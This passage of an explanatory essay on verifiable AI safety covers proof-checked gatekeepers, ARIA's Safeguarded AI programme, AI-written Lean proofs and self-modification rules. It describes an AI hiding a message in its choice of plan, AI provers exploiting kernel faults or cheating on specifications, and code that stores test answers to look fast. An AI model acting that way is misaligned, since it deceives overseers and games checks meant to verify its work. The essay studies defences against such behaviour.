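The model gives a range for demand but no probabilities within it. Economists call this *Knightian* uncertainty. The verifier must therefore assume the worst value, 1,000 MW. If nothing goes wrong, supply is at least 1,120 MW, which is enough. If the generator fails, supply could be only 970 MW, which is a shortage. If wind output drops below 120 MW, the model sets no minimum for it, so the verifier counts this as a shortage too. The probabilities of these two events add up to 6 in 10,000, and the gatekeeper rejects the plan.

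The AI then proposes keeping the gas plant running at 40 MW. Supply is now at least 1,010 MW even if the generator fails, so only low wind can cause a shortage. The probability of a shortage is at most 1 in 10,000, so the gatekeeper lets the plan through.

As with the car's safeguard, the bound on an approved plan would still follow from the model if developers retrained or replaced the AI.

But the model may be wrong. If a cheap tariff leads thousands of people to charge their cars at once, demand could reach 1,050 MW. Under the approved plan, a generator failure would then cause a power cut. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor to compare the world with the model while the system runs. If demand rises above 1,000 MW, the monitor would switch control to a simpler backup system, which might run the gas plant at full power.

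They also suggest that the guarantee account for the chance that the world model is wrong. If a proof covers *n* steps and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the proof justifies a confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is half an hour and ε is 1 in 10,000, that confidence is 99.5% for a day but only 17% for a year. A guarantee over a short period is therefore much easier to defend, and the system can return to a safe mode if it doesn't get a new approval before the period ends.

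An AI could hide information in a plan that satisfies the specification. If a million schedules are acceptable, the AI could encode a message in its choice among them. Nora Ammann, a contributor to the 2024 paper, proposes demanding a proof that the AI's answer is the only one that meets the stated requirements. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. For the grid, the requirements would have to single out one schedule, such as the cheapest safe one, with a rule for breaking ties.

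### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked, not by how likely they are to work.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Judgments of a group of people | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against some made by people | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
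| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Tests with randomly varied details |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic in which neural networks define some concepts | Automated search for failures, using outputs only |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and all audited by people | The same search, also using internal states |
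| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in any context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

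The grid example has a level 3 specification and a level 9 verifier. Its world model is also level 3 if experts have audited all of it. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They don't require level 10, because people can rely on a long proof if they understand the program that checks it, which may be only a few hundred lines long.

One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of its users. People are especially hard to model, because a description of human behaviour that was both readable and highly accurate would itself amount to a very capable AI. The paper's solution is to describe a set of things people might do and require the plan to be safe for all of them, as the grid model does with demand.

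The specification has to be something the AI can satisfy completely, such as "at most 2 shortages in 10,000". If it were "as few shortages as possible", the AI could always do more extreme things to reduce the number further. Dalrymple's original plan for a British research programme suggests limiting the probability that the AI injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This avoids counting accidents that would have happened anyway, but someone still has to define injury and what "doing nothing" means, since a grid controller that does nothing during a storm may cause a blackout.

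Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it can be easier to specify what a whole system must do than what each part must do. For example, engineers can require that a car never hit a pedestrian without defining "pedestrian" in pixel values. But the verifier still needs a model of how often the car's trained perception misses people, and building that model raises some of the same problems as testing. AI could also find cases where two proposed specifications differ, so that people can decide which one they meant.

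### Why the framework doesn't rely on tests or interpretability

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing can't provide enough assurance for very capable AI. They write that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Real attackers may also be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and powerful AI will create situations that no test anticipated. In his plan, Dalrymple adds that users can build programs that call a model repeatedly, and that there are even more possible programs than possible prompts.

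The 2024 paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that understanding how a structure works makes it safer, but weaker evidence for the value of formal proof, because bridge builders also use generous safety margins and learn from collapses.

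Interpretability could provide an alternative if researchers managed to extract a readable program from a trained network and prove it safe. The paper says this program might be far more complicated than the world model. For instance, the rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is much more complex. It also says that only experience will show which approach is easier in a given field. But chess is a favourable example for the paper's argument, because people invented its rules and wrote them down, and nobody has such rules for an economy.

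### The claim that proof is the only path

A year earlier, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had made the stronger claim that provably safe systems were the only path to controllable AGI (AI with human-level abilities across most intellectual work). They imagined computer chips that run only certified AI programs, and DNA synthesis machines and drones that operate only with a proof of safety. The proofs would also cover the hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

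They argue that a sufficiently powerful AI will find any weakness people leave, so people need proof that no weakness exists. Omohundro adds that complex systems are very unlikely to be safe by accident. He cites Gödel's completeness theorem as showing that any safety property a system has can be formally proved.

The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every mathematical structure satisfying the axioms. A program can be safe without its safety following from the axioms in this way, as with Pérez-Acle's safe program that a rulebook can't certify. The rest of the argument gives a good reason to want proofs, especially against a capable attacker, but it doesn't show that people can obtain them for the properties that matter most.

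### Dickson's objections and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that these proposals ignored limits familiar to engineers. A proof applies to symbols, but physics, chemistry and biology don't have a complete set of rules from which a program could deduce what will happen. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that its landing software was free of certain internal faults, but the proof didn't cover risks outside the software. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

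Omohundro replies that known physics already covers everything relevant to ordinary machines, and that each branch of engineering has simpler models with known limits. People trust bridges because engineers follow such models. A proof checker could usefully confirm that an AI's bridge design follows the same models, but confidence that bridges built this way stay up would still come from theory, measurement and experience.

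Ammann gives a better answer, arguing that a world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen, as long as reality stays within the limits it sets. The grid model's conclusion, for example, holds for any demand between 950 and 1,000 MW. A wider range is more likely to include the actual demand, but it leads the gatekeeper to reject more plans. If the range were 900 to 1,200 MW, the gatekeeper would reject even the second plan.

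The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can find limits that are both reliable and narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the group drafted the 2024 paper, calls the claim that this is feasible "risible" and wants to see a demonstration. He also says that monitoring would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That second criticism applies to an unconditional guarantee, but the paper's guarantee depends on a model, and the monitor is there to check that model.

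More generally, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them visible. They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is plausible, but the AI's model might exist only in its weights, where no one can audit it.

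Dickson adds that even with the right equations, people would lack the measurements to put into them. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A map of one millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson thinks that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a whole body.

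Ammann replies that complete measurements matter only for exact predictions. To show that a virus can't infect people, one would only need to show that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell. This check would reject some useful gene therapies and miss DNA that does harm in some other way, and Ammann accepts that the full system she has in mind is beyond current abilities. Still, her reply shows that Dickson's whole-body simulation isn't the only possible method.

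Omohundro concedes more in his reply on the same subject. He describes a biosafety board that would judge which DNA sequences are safe and list the permitted ones. The proof would show only that the synthesis machine can't make anything else. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. But the 2024 paper, which they co-wrote, describes a "bioengineering agent" that would verify for a given sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

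Harm can also pass through other people and systems. Someone might put a chatbot's answer in a speech or send it to a stranger, so the person writing the world model can't know whose mind to include. Another critic describes a program that sends only ordinary requests, one of which happens to trigger an unknown bug in a database elsewhere on the internet. Ruling this out would require describing every system the program might affect, including bugs that nobody has discovered.

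Ammann largely accepts this objection. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She recommends it for fields with good scientific models where individual choices average out, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Omohundro says he focuses on securing infrastructure against attacks by AI. If the database has no exploitable bugs, nobody needs to prove that a particular program won't trigger one.

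These positions are sensible but much narrower than a path to controllable AGI. An AI that builds its successor works mostly with language, code and experimental results. Its most important output is a new set of weights, and no one has a world model that predicts what those weights will do once people use them. A gatekeeper could limit which computers such an AI uses and which files it changes, but it couldn't yet check whether the successor is safe.

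Dickson also asks how the owner of a machine would know that a proof describes that particular machine, with no altered parts or back doors. Ammann's 2026 plan for the British programme lists this as a problem that is still open, and suggests that work on supply-chain security and cryptography may help.

### Learning the world model

Bengio proposes that AI learn the world model instead of relying on experts to write it. Since many explanations can fit the same data, he wants the system to keep all the plausible ones and weight each by its probability given the data.

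Suppose three theories fit everything people have observed about a new type of grid battery, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. If the first is true, running the battery at full power can't start a fire. If the second is true, it starts one once in 1,000 times, and if the third is true, half the time. The average fire risk, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.09 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 1 in 200. Nearly all of that risk comes from the third theory, which is probably false. Someone who used only the most likely theory would miss the risk entirely. A gatekeeper that allows a fire risk of at most 1 in 1,000 would reject the plan until an experiment had ruled out the third theory.

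Nobody can list and weigh every possible theory, but as Dalrymple and colleagues explain, a neural network can learn to produce theories roughly in proportion to their probability. More training should make these proportions more accurate, and people could inspect the theories if the network has to express them in a readable form. Dalrymple and colleagues place this approach at level 2, or level 4 with further checks.

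*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) develops the idea into a proposal for a system called *Scientist AI*. The system would explain observations and answer questions but wouldn't act in the world or pursue goals there. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates whether another AI's proposed action would cause harm.

This reduces the need for a complete set of hand-written rules, though people still have to specify what counts as harm. A system without goals also has less reason to deceive its users. But the network that weighs the theories is itself trained. It should approach the right answer with enough computation, but we can't tell from this how far off it is today. In the battery example, a network that overlooked the third theory would estimate the risk at less than 1 in 10,000 and approve the plan.

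### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of the framework is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. Dalrymple's plan, first published in February 2024, was to show a gatekeeper working in at least one narrow field, such as balancing electricity grids. One set of teams would build a language for world models, specifications and proofs. A second group would adapt leading AI models to write the world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify, and other teams would apply the results.

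Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries and companies compete over AI. Each might find it worthwhile to agree to use superhuman AI only behind gatekeepers if they believed that gatekeepers could make such AI safe within 15 years and, in the meantime, provide more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. These thresholds came from a deliberately simplified model, but they show how much the plan relied on others choosing to wait.

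ARIA cancelled the main phase of the programme's machine-learning work shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in a November interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial development would soon provide many of the abilities the programme had planned to pay for. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into its mathematical tools.

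Dickson predicted that AI wouldn't be a major help with formal verification until it was superintelligent. That prediction already looks too pessimistic about writing proofs, though writing accurate world models is a different task.

ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as grids. According to the programme's web page, the original plan assumed that AI with dangerous uses might not become openly available, and events had disproved this. The assumption mattered because a gatekeeper protects people only from the AI it is applied to, and the protection is easy to avoid if anyone can get a similar model without a gatekeeper.

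Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, said in a new plan published in May 2026 that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. It will focus on tools that let large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and hardware, with cybersecurity as the first application. Dalrymple had suggested starting with a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on.

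There is better evidence for this goal than for the original one. In HACMS, an earlier American defence programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The work needed for a proof grew too quickly with the size of the software, but AI may now be able to do much of it.

Results from the gatekeeper work are more modest. In the project that ARIA highlights, on medicine supply chains, the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled their processes mathematically and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test tools. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a later page, lists at least 11 theory projects as active and invites further applications to build and verify security-critical components. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

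People would still have to trust AI under the new plan. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and one aim of the programme is to help people audit these. But AI would help to write them too. If the AI that drafted the grid model left out the possible generator failure, the gatekeeper would approve the first plan on the basis of a valid proof.

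## Checking what a system produces instead of the system

A gatekeeper for a power grid needs a model of generators, wind and demand. But an AI can produce other things that people can check with much less knowledge of the outside world, such as a mathematical proof or a program that sorts a list. People can judge these products without understanding the AI that made them.

Checking what a system produces works because checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The confirmation is equally good however the numbers were found and whether or not their source is honest.

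Ordinary mathematical proofs don't have this advantage to the same degree, because they skip steps that an expert reader can fill in. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, several mathematicians worked on it for two months before one of them found a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. A *proof assistant* such as Lean requires every step to be written in a formal language. Its *kernel*, a small program that people have to trust, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules. This check requires no mathematical insight, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof.

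### A program that comes with its proof

In the 1990s, the computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee applied this idea to software from untrusted sources and called it *proof-carrying code*. In outline, it works like this:

1. The user writes a specification.
2. The producer writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A trusted tool turns the program and the specification into an exact theorem, such as "for every input, this program's output meets this specification".
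4. The kernel checks that the proof establishes that theorem.
5. The user runs the program only if the kernel accepts the proof.

Suppose the user wants to sort lists of numbers and specifies only that the output must be in order, with no number larger than the one after it. The kernel would correctly accept a proof that a program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The user also has to require that the output be a permutation of the input, with the same numbers, each appearing as many times as in the input. For the input 3, 1, 2, the only acceptable output is then 1, 2, 3.

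One program that meets both requirements starts with an empty list and inserts the input numbers one at a time, each just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. If the list was in order before an insertion, everything to the left of the new number is smaller and everything to the right is at least as large, so the list is still in order. Each insertion also adds exactly one number from the input. By induction, the program sorts lists of any length.

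Sha's checker for sorted lists examined each result as it came out, but this proof covers every list before the program runs. Neither check depends on the weights of an AI that wrote the program. If developers retrained or replaced the AI, the kernel's approval would still mean the same thing, as long as the AI couldn't alter the kernel or the specification.

### How AI has changed the cost

Until recently, formal proofs took so much work to write that this approach was limited to small pieces of critical software and a fraction of mathematics. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a multi-year community project to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean proof in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Humans occasionally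 suggested priorities, but according to Anthropic's longer account they wrote no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the result has 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). The work exposed many slips and 34 more noteworthy problems in published arguments that experts had relied on for decades. The most substantial problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, for which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues used a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

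Progress on software has been almost as fast. VeriContest is a collection of 1,007 programming-competition problems, each with an expert-reviewed specification and a program written in Rust. In May 2026 its makers reported that the best model, GPT-5.5, could prove 13.95% of the programs correct at the first attempt. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of the programs correct in about 35 hours for $1,792.

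The two results aren't directly comparable. Opus worked in Lean instead of the benchmark's own verification tool, and it could submit each proof up to 40 times, though 71% passed on the first submission. But Opus also used the benchmark's tool to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, so better models probably explain much of the gain.

One of these programs reverses the digits of a number. The hard part of the proof is finding an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. The program moves digits one at a time from the end of the input to the end of the result, so for 123 it goes through the pairs (123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant here is that moving the remaining digits across always gives 321. Opus found the invariant without seeing the reference proof, and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes.

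Larger programs are harder to verify. *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) gave Opus 5.5 up to 100 tool calls for each of 159 programs. It proved 89.2% of the smaller programs but only 50% of the larger ones, which average 289 lines. The older Opus 4.5 proved only 3.8% overall. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on writing both code and proofs for 43 software projects with several interdependent parts. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, completed 27 projects within 90 minutes each. It proved 87% of the individual specifications, but the ones it missed tended to depend on properties of the whole project. Newer models would probably do better.

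AI provers are also useful outside benchmarks. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used them to complete proofs about cryptographic code written for real products. Cryptography suits this approach because its requirements are already mathematical.

### Correct programs that nobody wants

A verifier can accept most programs while checking very little about them. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier method for generating verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. On one set of problems, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs came with any stated requirement on the output. For the rest, the verifier had confirmed little more than that the program was well formed and would finish. The method had never asked for such requirements, so the researchers blame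 the habit of reporting a single "verified" figure.

Even a stated requirement can be too weak. In the researchers' example, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification only requires the answer to be at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. In their own system, 11–15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests, even though every program had to prove something from a separate specification.

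The sorting specification also has gaps. It sets no time limit, so it permits a program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one. For 20 different numbers, that could take more than two billion billion attempts, or about 77 years at a billion per second. Such gaps cause problems in practice. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems, but only 6 passed the contest's tests, because 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory. The agents in *Vero* sometimes replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler one that was easier to prove correct. This wasn't cheating, since the specifications allowed it, but an AI that gets credit only for proofs has an incentive to sacrifice anything the specification doesn't require.

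A sorting program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger. The theorem concerns the list that the program returns, so the proof would still be valid. Users can run the program without network access, or choose a language in which the specification has to cover such effects, but somebody still has to think of the effects.

The theorem may also describe a simplified version of the program. Li and Wang treat decimal numbers as exact in their proofs, but a computer rounds them, so in the usual format 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Their proofs show that the algorithm is correct but don't guarantee that the Rust program's answers are correct to the last digit.

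### What people still have to trust

The kernel's approval is reliable only if the kernel itself is correct. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) describes a fault, fixed in July, that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. A separately written checker didn't have this fault but had a different one. Ramana Kumar, who found the kernel fault, showed that a single proof could exploit both. Six days earlier, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) had announced a fix for another kernel fault, which a researcher had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

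Such faults matter more when an AI writes the proofs. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true gains nothing from fooling the kernel, but an AI rewarded in training for accepted proofs may learn to do whatever gets them accepted. In *Vero*, the grader rejected 14% of the best agent's failed specifications as cheating. ARIA's Dalrymple argues that a trusted kernel is still much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove correctness for every case. That seems right, but the advantage shrinks if a more capable prover can find faults that people have missed.

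Faults outside the kernel can also produce false theorems. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a bogus proof of only a few lines that exploits a text function whose compiled version gives a different result from its mathematical definition. Combining the two results "proves" that an empty piece of text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from that contradiction. The trick needs an extra axiom that amounts to trusting the compiler, which Lean lists when a user checks the proof's axioms. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a separate tool confirmed that its theorem is the same as the one in Lean's main mathematical library. Serbanuta and colleagues also check axioms and reject any submission that changes the theorem.

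A verified program also relies on software and hardware that nobody has verified. Ten AI agents wrote a compression program in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file under a gigabyte restores the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack the program with more than 105 million test runs. These found no memory faults in the program's own code, but they did find one in the runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes also crashed the part of the program that opens archives, about which the agents had proved nothing.

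### Reading specifications

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark calls this approach "vericoding". A person writes the specification, an AI writes the program and the proof, and a small checker accepts or rejects them. People then have to read the specification, but not the program or the proof.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means checking one line about whole numbers instead of 13 million lines of proof. Software specifications are rarely so short compared with what they describe. Li and Wang's specifications average 87 lines, for programs that average 171. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a median specification of 16 lines in a benchmark of mostly small programs, but 117 in one based on repairs to real software.

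AI can help write specifications, but in the VeriContest evaluation from May it was less reliable at this than at programming. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from a plain description 92% of the time, but an acceptable specification only 48% of the time. Developers can check a specification by running it on examples. A specification for sorting should accept [1, 2, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 2], and reject [1, 2] and an empty list. Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications with examples. They checked another 171 one by one, but only 40 of the remaining 178. Testing with examples is useful, but it misses any gap that the examples don't expose.

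### Drexler's services

Before language models wrote much code, K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed organising AI development around limited tasks. It describes self-improvement as the automation of research and development, whereas researchers had often imagined it happening inside a single opaque agent. In this model, many AI systems each provide a service, such as designing a chip or testing a program, and one of these services is developing new ones. AI technology could then improve itself at an accelerating rate without any one system rewriting itself.

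Drexler thought deep-learning methods might stay opaque, but argued that people could still control them by limiting each system's task, information and resources. A chip-design service, for example, needs no access to the company's bank account. Other services can criticise its designs, and people can check them before anyone builds the chip. Drexler didn't think every task needed a formal specification, and accepted that services would reduce the control problem without solving it. Services could even make it easier for someone to build a dangerous agent.

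As Drexler forecast, AI is speeding up AI research through code, experiments and data, mostly without models editing their own weights. He also argued that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over services, but developers now use the same general model to write code, choose experiments and grade results. Each task can have boundaries, but a fault in the model may appear in all of them, so a "critic" that shares weights with a "designer" is a weak check on it.

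A task boundary works best when people can check what the system produces. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem used a general-purpose model, but nobody had to examine the model's motives because the agents had one fixed goal and a kernel checked the result. Much of AI research produces things that are harder to check.

| Research output | What people can check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
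| Proof about an algorithm | Every step, down to the axioms | Whether it is the theorem they need |
| Faster training code | Its speed, and whether its results match the old code's | Whether small rounding differences matter |
| Experimental result | Whether the same code gives the same numbers again | Whether the numbers support the conclusion |
| Training data | Its format, size and origin | What a model will learn from it |
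| Trained successor | Its size, training record and test scores | How it will behave where nobody tested it |

Code speed is one of the better cases for checking outputs. Anthropic repeatedly tests Claude's ability to make training code faster, and measures the improvement by timing the code. A program could look fast by storing the answers to the test inputs. A proof that the old and new code agree on every input would rule out wrong results on other inputs, and timing the code on fresh inputs would show whether it is fast only on those whose answers it stored.

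A successor's values have no comparable check. Suppose a proof showed that a training program carries out gradient descent correctly. That program could still have produced the agents that ignored the coin, because their training didn't malfunction. The proof would cover the process that sets the weights, but nobody can yet write "this model will not deceive people" as a theorem about those weights. A developer could verify every line of code used to build a successor and still have to judge the successor by testing it, examining its internals or trusting the way it was trained.

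## Accepting or rejecting a self-modification: proof, trial and statistics

An AI system may make thousands of changes to itself, too many for a developer to review, and people can't read changes to its weights at all. Researchers have therefore proposed rules that a program can apply automatically to decide which changes take effect. One rule requires a proof that the change is an improvement. Another adopts the change provisionally and keeps it if it performs well. A third requires statistical evidence from fresh tests. The 2017 dispute between Steunebrink and the supporters of the draft principle was between proof and trial, and the statistical rule came later.

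### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the strictest version of the proof rule. A Gödel machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial software, the resources its actions use and the rewards they bring, and whatever people know about the environment, including probabilities. A *utility function* defines success, typically as the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

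The proof searcher considers programs that would rewrite the machine, each paired with a possible proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. It can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of logic, so it can't insert a false step. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the software as it is. The rewrite can change anything, including the proof searcher.

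Leaving the software as it is includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose the present software would earn 100 points over the rest of the machine's life if it never changed, while rewrite A would earn 110 but delete the proof searcher to save memory. If another hour of searching would lose 2 points but find rewrite B, which would earn 130, then leaving the software alone for now would earn 128. The machine therefore can't prove that A is better. This is why Schmidhuber calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's resources and its initial way of searching.

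Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement that it can't prove is useful. He comments that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either", but people routinely adopt useful changes without proof because experiments suggest that they work. For a large language model, nobody can prove what a new set of weights will do in the world. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, show that no algorithm can decide in general whether a self-change is an improvement. Like Rice's theorem, this result still allows proofs about particular changes. They also report that practical self-improving systems have given up formal guarantees and rely on measurements.

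### The Löbian obstacle

A proof-based system has a further problem if its successor will also act on proofs. Suppose the parent reasons in a formal system T, and its successor will too, taking any action that it has proved safe. The parent can't check the successor's proofs, because they don't exist yet. To approve the successor in advance, the parent has to prove that whatever T proves is true, which means proving "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ.

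*Löb's theorem* shows that this is too much to ask. If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ itself. The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent system with basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom, and call the result T′. It follows in T′ that T doesn't prove φ.
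3. If T′ contained a contradiction, T could prove φ, because assuming that φ is false would lead to that contradiction. Since T′ proves that T doesn't prove φ, it also proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T′ must then be inconsistent. So T proves φ.

The parent needs the guarantee for every φ, including "0 = 1" and "this dangerous action is safe". T would therefore prove all of these, so its proofs would be worthless. A consistent parent can't give this kind of approval even to an exact copy of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the problem the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013.

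One response is to give the parent a stronger formal system than the successor. A parent that uses T plus an axiom that whatever T proves is true can approve a successor that uses T. But each generation is then weaker than the one before. A parent that starts with 100 such axioms, each stating that whatever the level below proves is true, can approve a line of at most 100 successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to keep the generations equally strong, for example by leaving the number of remaining levels unspecified. They regarded the puzzle as only partly solved, and left open how to extend a solution to agents that reason with probabilities.

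Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares pointed out in 2014 that a system can also trust its successors too much. Suppose a system has to install a security patch at some point. Today's version proves that tomorrow's version will install it, so it doesn't do so itself. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever installs the patch. A deadline prevents this *procrastination paradox* because the last version before the deadline can't pass the job on, but a system meant to run indefinitely has no last version. Fallenstein and Soares had only partial solutions that avoided both problems.

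The obstacle matters less if nobody has to trust unseen proofs. A fixed kernel can check each of the successor's proofs as it arrives, and the proof about the car's safeguard holds for any controller. Neither approach requires a system to prove that its own reasoning is always correct. However, the kernel or safeguard has to stay outside the part of the system that changes.

### Changes on trial

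Steunebrink's approach, experience-based AI, does not require proof in advance that a self-modification is beneficial. The Future of Life Institute's project summary, *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, lists three objections to such proofs. They rely on idealised assumptions about the world and about the constraints that people mean to impose. Löb's theorem makes proof-based systems gradually lose trust in their later versions. Finding provably beneficial changes also takes either great foresight or an impossibly long search.

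Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, add that a system might optimise itself perfectly for a flawed utility function. This criticism applies to the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber himself proposed.

The objection about assumptions is correct, but it also applies to trials, because relying on a trial means assuming that later situations will resemble those in it. The objection about search is weaker than it was, because language models can now propose changes easily, although proving that the changes are beneficial remains hard. A flawed goal is a problem for trials too, since somebody has to decide what counts as doing well.

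Changes in experience-based AI are fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. For example, a delivery robot that slips on a wet floor might add one small piece of knowledge, that stopping takes twice as long on wet floors, while keeping everything it knew before. At first the new piece has little influence on what the robot does. Each time the robot stops on a wet floor, it tests the prediction and raises or lowers the piece's rating. If the prediction keeps failing, the robot deletes the piece, which undoes the change.

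The main prototype is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which Steunebrink and colleagues described in 2013. It starts from a small "seed" of human-written code. As it runs, it builds models of its environment and of itself, and drops those that perform badly. Because computing power is limited, it prioritizes the reasoning that matters most for its goals. By observing others, the prototype learned to hold a real-time dialogue with people through more than one channel of communication. That is good evidence that such a system can learn a complex task, but it doesn't show that the system will stay within its constraints under pressure.

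AERA can't rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations. Its designers excluded that part because a system that could rewrite it might escape its constraints. They also intended AERA to work for long periods without intervention. In their design, people can't control the system directly and can only give it instructions, which it evaluates using what it knows, as a person would. If it misjudged an instruction to stop, the protected motivations would be the main defence.

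The rating alone doesn't stop a harmful change that does well during its trial. Suppose the robot learns to save time by waiting in front of a fire exit. The change does well on 300 trips and its rating climbs, because waiting there does harm only when there is a fire. By the rule of three, 300 trips without harm show only that the harm probably occurs on fewer than 1% of trips. If someone is injured, deleting the new piece restores the robot's old knowledge but doesn't undo the injury.

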